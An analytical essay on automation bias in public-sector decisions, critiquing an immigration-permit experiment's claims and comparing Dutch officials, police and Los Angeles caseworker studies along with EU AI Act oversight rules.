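Because participants missed some of the wrong recommendations, Janssen and colleagues conclude that algorithms "might easily blind people". To show that the advice blinded participants, the researchers would need evidence that people accepted wrong advice on cases they would otherwise have decided correctly, but the article reports only how many of the 30 cases people got right. These totals limit how often people can have followed wrong advice, but are consistent with a good deal of automation bias or with none.

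### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias is undue deference to an automated system. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) write in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* that people who show it ignore information that contradicts the system, or do not search for such information thoroughly. Researchers have documented it mainly in aviation and health care, where people routinely work with reliable automation.

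Suppose a system recommends rejecting a highly skilled migrant who earns €4,500 a month because somebody entered the applicant's age as 30 instead of 29. Under the 2026 amounts, that salary is too low for a 30-year-old but enough for a 29-year-old. An official who would normally have noticed the age in the file, but rejects the application because the system recommends it, shows automation bias. If the official would have rejected the application anyway, because they did not know about the lower minimum for younger people, the mistake is an ordinary error.

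Accepting wrong advice can also be reasonable. If a system was right in 99 of the last 100 cases and a full check takes an hour, an official may sensibly check only the files that look odd, and will occasionally miss a mistake. Confirmation bias is another reason officials may accept wrong advice. An official who already believes that an applicant earns too little may accept a recommendation to refuse the permit because it matches that belief, but might have ignored a recommendation to grant it.

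All these officials over-rely on the system, so a test for automation bias has to show what people would have decided without the advice.

One way to tell whether wrong advice caused an error is to record people's own decisions before showing them the advice. The advice probably caused the error if someone switched from a right answer to a wrong one, but it did not if their first answer was already wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people distinguish right from wrong AI advice, and 20 of them recorded these first decisions. Sixteen also reported the accuracy of final decisions, but Raees and Papangelis point out that accuracy alone cannot show whether people relied on the advice appropriately.

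The alternative is to give the same cases to people without advice and compare error rates, as the tutoring study did. Janssen and colleagues had a condition without advice, so they could have reported this comparison for the cases where the advice was wrong.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc say a test should also present the same advice as coming from a human expert, because people may defer to any adviser who seems competent. Without this comparison, the test cannot show that people deferred because the advice was automated. The immigration experiment had no human adviser.

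### What the total scores allow

Of the 30 recommendations, 15 were wrong. With machine learning, participants made 5.35 mistakes on average. If every mistake was in a case with wrong advice, they followed wrong advice in 5.35 of 15 cases, or about 36 per cent. With business rules, they made 4.20 mistakes on average, which gives a maximum of 28 per cent. The table shows these upper limits for each group, calculated from the published averages.

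| Participants | Machine learning | Business rules |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 46% | 38% |
| Experienced | 26% | 18% |
| Both groups | 36% | 28% |

The true rates may be lower, because people can also reject right advice, but Janssen and colleagues write that participants did take several incorrect recommendations to be correct. On average, participants must have rejected at least 64 per cent of the wrong advice from machine learning and 72 per cent of that from the rules. It is hard to say that they followed the advice blindly, although an agency would still worry about an official who accepts a third of a system's mistakes.

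The upper limits do not measure automation bias either, because people also made mistakes without advice, 6.80 on average. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the cases, people without advice got 3.4 of the 15 cases with wrong advice wrong, or 23 per cent. Wrong advice from machine learning could then have raised that error rate to as much as 36 per cent. But the cases the algorithms got wrong, with their exceptions and ambiguous wording, may have been hard for people too. If all the unaided mistakes were on those cases, people got 45 per cent of them wrong without advice, and an error rate of 36 per cent with advice would be an improvement.

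Average accuracy was higher with advice than without it, so the totals show no net harm. Wrong advice could still have caused mistakes in particular cases if right advice prevented more.

Janssen and colleagues also write that people caught more of the mistakes made by the rules than by machine learning. They infer this from the higher total score with the rules, but people could have reached that score by accepting more of the right recommendations, without catching more mistakes.

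### Why did advice help if half of it was wrong?

The higher scores are puzzling. If ten of 20 applications deserve a permit, an algorithm that is wrong half the time in each group recommends granting five of the deserving applications and five of the undeserving ones. Its recommendation to grant therefore leaves the chance that an applicant deserves a permit at 50 per cent, the same as without the algorithm.

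Anyone who relies on such advice should do worse. People without advice got 23.2 cases right. If they had followed the algorithm instead of their own judgement in a random fifth of the cases, they would have got about 21.6 right. Participants got 24.65 right with machine learning and 25.80 with business rules, so either something other than the bare yes-or-no advice helped, or the errors were not evenly spread.

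The gain could be explained by where the errors fell, if the wrong advice was mostly on easy cases, where people could spot it, and the right advice was mostly on hard cases, where they needed it. Some of the planted mistakes were obvious, but exceptions and ambiguous wording probably made other cases with wrong advice harder for people as well. The errors may therefore have been concentrated on the hard cases instead.

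The other information on the screen may also have helped. Someone who had forgotten a legal requirement could find it in the business rules even when the recommendation was wrong. With machine learning, participants could have used the certainty estimates to spot wrong advice, if the estimates were lower for it.

Advice can also make people read more closely. Janssen and colleagues asked participants to judge whether the algorithm was right. People may reread the file when a recommendation contradicts their first impression, so even random advice would lead them to recheck some of their own mistakes. If this caused the gain, an agency could get the same benefit by asking officials to check their decisions twice.

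The remaining explanations do not involve advice. If the same people worked under all three conditions, those who did the unaided cases first would have had more practice by the time they got advice. The researchers randomised the order of the decisions, which should have prevented this if the order also mixed the kinds of support. If there were instead 180 different people, the groups with advice may already have been better at the task. The article does not describe randomly assigning people to the kinds of support.

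The high error rate also makes it harder to generalise about automation bias. People who notice several obvious mistakes in half an hour have good reason to distrust the next recommendation, unlike an official whose system has been right for months. Janssen and colleagues argue that the results indicate what could happen under time pressure, but this defence does not help much, because they report no time limit and some participants took almost four times as long as others.

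In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, social psychologist Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people who used AI that gave them direct answers relied on it more over time and were then worse at noticing even obvious errors. A session of at most 75 minutes with an unreliable algorithm could easily miss this effect.

### Experiments with Dutch officials

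Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands that compared advice from an algorithm with advice from humans. Participants acted as members of a school board and chose which of three new teachers would lose her job. For each teacher they saw a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. Half read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

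The table gives the percentage of participants who followed the score and dismissed the teacher who had the lowest one.

| Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8 | 9.5 |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8 | 8.6 |

Among citizens, the source made no significant difference. Civil servants were significantly less likely to follow advice from the algorithm than advice from the consultants, which is the opposite of automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. Tax officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and the government resigned in January 2021, a few weeks before the third experiment. A third of the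 civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the two sources about equally often (6.9 per cent against 8.8).

This is good evidence against a general tendency to trust algorithms more than people, but weaker evidence that officials would catch a system's mistakes. The contrary evidence was in the same small table as the score, whereas participants in the immigration experiment had to find it in a case file. The dismissal decisions also had no correct answer, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc could measure whether people followed the score but not whether they were right to override it.

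In the second experiment, participants deferred more selectively. When the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname, 12.3 per cent of participants of Dutch descent dismissed her, compared with 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one. The difference is only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.04), and it was about the same size or larger when the score came from consultants. The civil servants did the reverse, dismissing the Moroccan-Dutch teacher less often (5.0 per cent against 8.3), perhaps because the scandal had made them alert to discrimination. Such selective deference would matter in immigration decisions, where files include the applicant's country of origin and religion, but Janssen and colleagues do not report whether participants accepted wrong advice more readily for some nationalities.

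In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested 124 Dutch police officers for confirmation bias. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each crime chose one of two locations to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of the locations, with or without a short explanation. In earlier interviews, other officers had said which location fitted their professional judgement. For the robbery, they picked the one near the motorway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars.

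Officers trusted the AI more when it recommended the location that fitted. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust was about 5.3 for advice that fitted, with or without an explanation. For advice that did not fit, it was 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. Explanations had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.33). Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

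Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers do not blindly trust AI. Their results support the idea that people prefer advice that confirms their own view, and an official with that preference will miss mistakes that they and the system both make. But average trust stayed above the middle of the scale even when the advice went against professional judgement. The researchers also had a group that got no AI recommendation, but they left it out of the analysis because it was not relevant to their hypotheses. Without that group, the published results cannot show how often the advice changed an officer's choice.

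### Wrong suggestions in a caseworker trial

A recent American trial made the comparison missing from the immigration experiment. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits but do not decide the applications. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food-assistance programme. A randomly chosen 31 worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question. The researchers set the accuracy of these simulated chatbots at between 53 and 100 per cent.

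For 35 questions, the researchers had both a right and a wrong suggestion and could compare each with unaided caseworkers' answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Unaided | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0 | 29.7 | 85.4 |
| Medium (11) | 53.9 | 22.2 | 79.1 |
| Hard (20) | 22.4 | 13.2 | 67.7 |
| All 35 | 38.0 | 18.5 | 72.9 |

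Wrong suggestions halved the caseworkers' accuracy and lowered it most on easy questions, which most people could answer by themselves. The researchers classified questions as easy because the unaided group had done well on them, which probably exaggerates the drop on those questions somewhat. The drop across all 35 questions does not have this problem and is strong evidence that wrong advice causes errors. However, the trial had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show that caseworkers deferred to the chatbot because it was a machine.

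Caseworkers with the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, still scored 8 percentage points higher overall than those without a chatbot. So a rise in total scores can hide serious harm from wrong advice, as it might have done in the immigration experiment.

The overall gain is easier to explain here, however. The questions had four or five possible answers, so guessing would get 20 to 25 per cent right, and a suggestion that is right 53 per cent of the time is informative. Unaided caseworkers got only 49 per cent right, so they would have done slightly better by copying every suggestion from even the worst chatbot. In the immigration experiment, by contrast, copying the algorithm would have lowered participants' accuracy from 77 to 50 per cent.

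The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. Their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04), and they reported following about 70 per cent of suggestions regardless of quality. They also relied too little on good advice. Even those whose chatbot was always right answered only 65 per cent of hard questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues consider this unused advice the larger problem as chatbots improve.

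The harm is easy to overlook in shorter accounts of the trial. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, a summary published by Nava, which developed the real chatbot, the research team reports an average accuracy gain of 40 per cent but no result for wrong suggestions.

### Should more than one person decide?

Janssen and colleagues suggest involving more than one person in a decision, because "no single decision maker was able to detect all mistakes". They also suggest using algorithms only for suitable decisions and handling exceptions manually.

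The article also reports that a small portion of participants decided every case correctly. This conflicts with its statement about undetected mistakes unless all of those participants worked without an algorithm, because anyone who had an algorithm's help must have rejected all of its wrong recommendations. The article does not report which condition they were in.

The proposal makes sense even if a few people did catch everything, because most did not. In every case, most participants were right, so a majority vote of the whole group would have made no mistakes. A smaller panel would help too. If three people each decide 82 per cent of cases correctly, as participants did with machine learning, and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right in about 92 per cent of cases.

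In an office, the mistakes would probably not be independent. Three officials who see the same wrong recommendation may all accept it for the same reason, and a colleague who countersigns a decision may defer to the first official as well as to the algorithm. An agency could reduce this problem by having one person decide without seeing the advice, then examining the cases where that person's decision differs from it. This would take more staff time, and agencies often introduce algorithms to save staff time. Janssen and colleagues did not test panels.

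### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand the systems' limitations and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include AI that helps authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits.

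These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable shortly before then. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new date for systems listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027.

The Act requires two people to check a result separately only when a system identifies people biometrically. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that even then, the Act allows exceptions for some uses in migration, border control and asylum. An immigration agency that wanted two officials to decide each residence application would have to introduce that rule itself.

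Requiring awareness of automation bias may not be enough. The legal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The Dutch civil servants were aware of the risks after the benefits scandal, and they followed the algorithm less. But the caseworkers' poor estimates of chatbot accuracy suggest that people also need to know how often a system goes wrong and on which kinds of cases.
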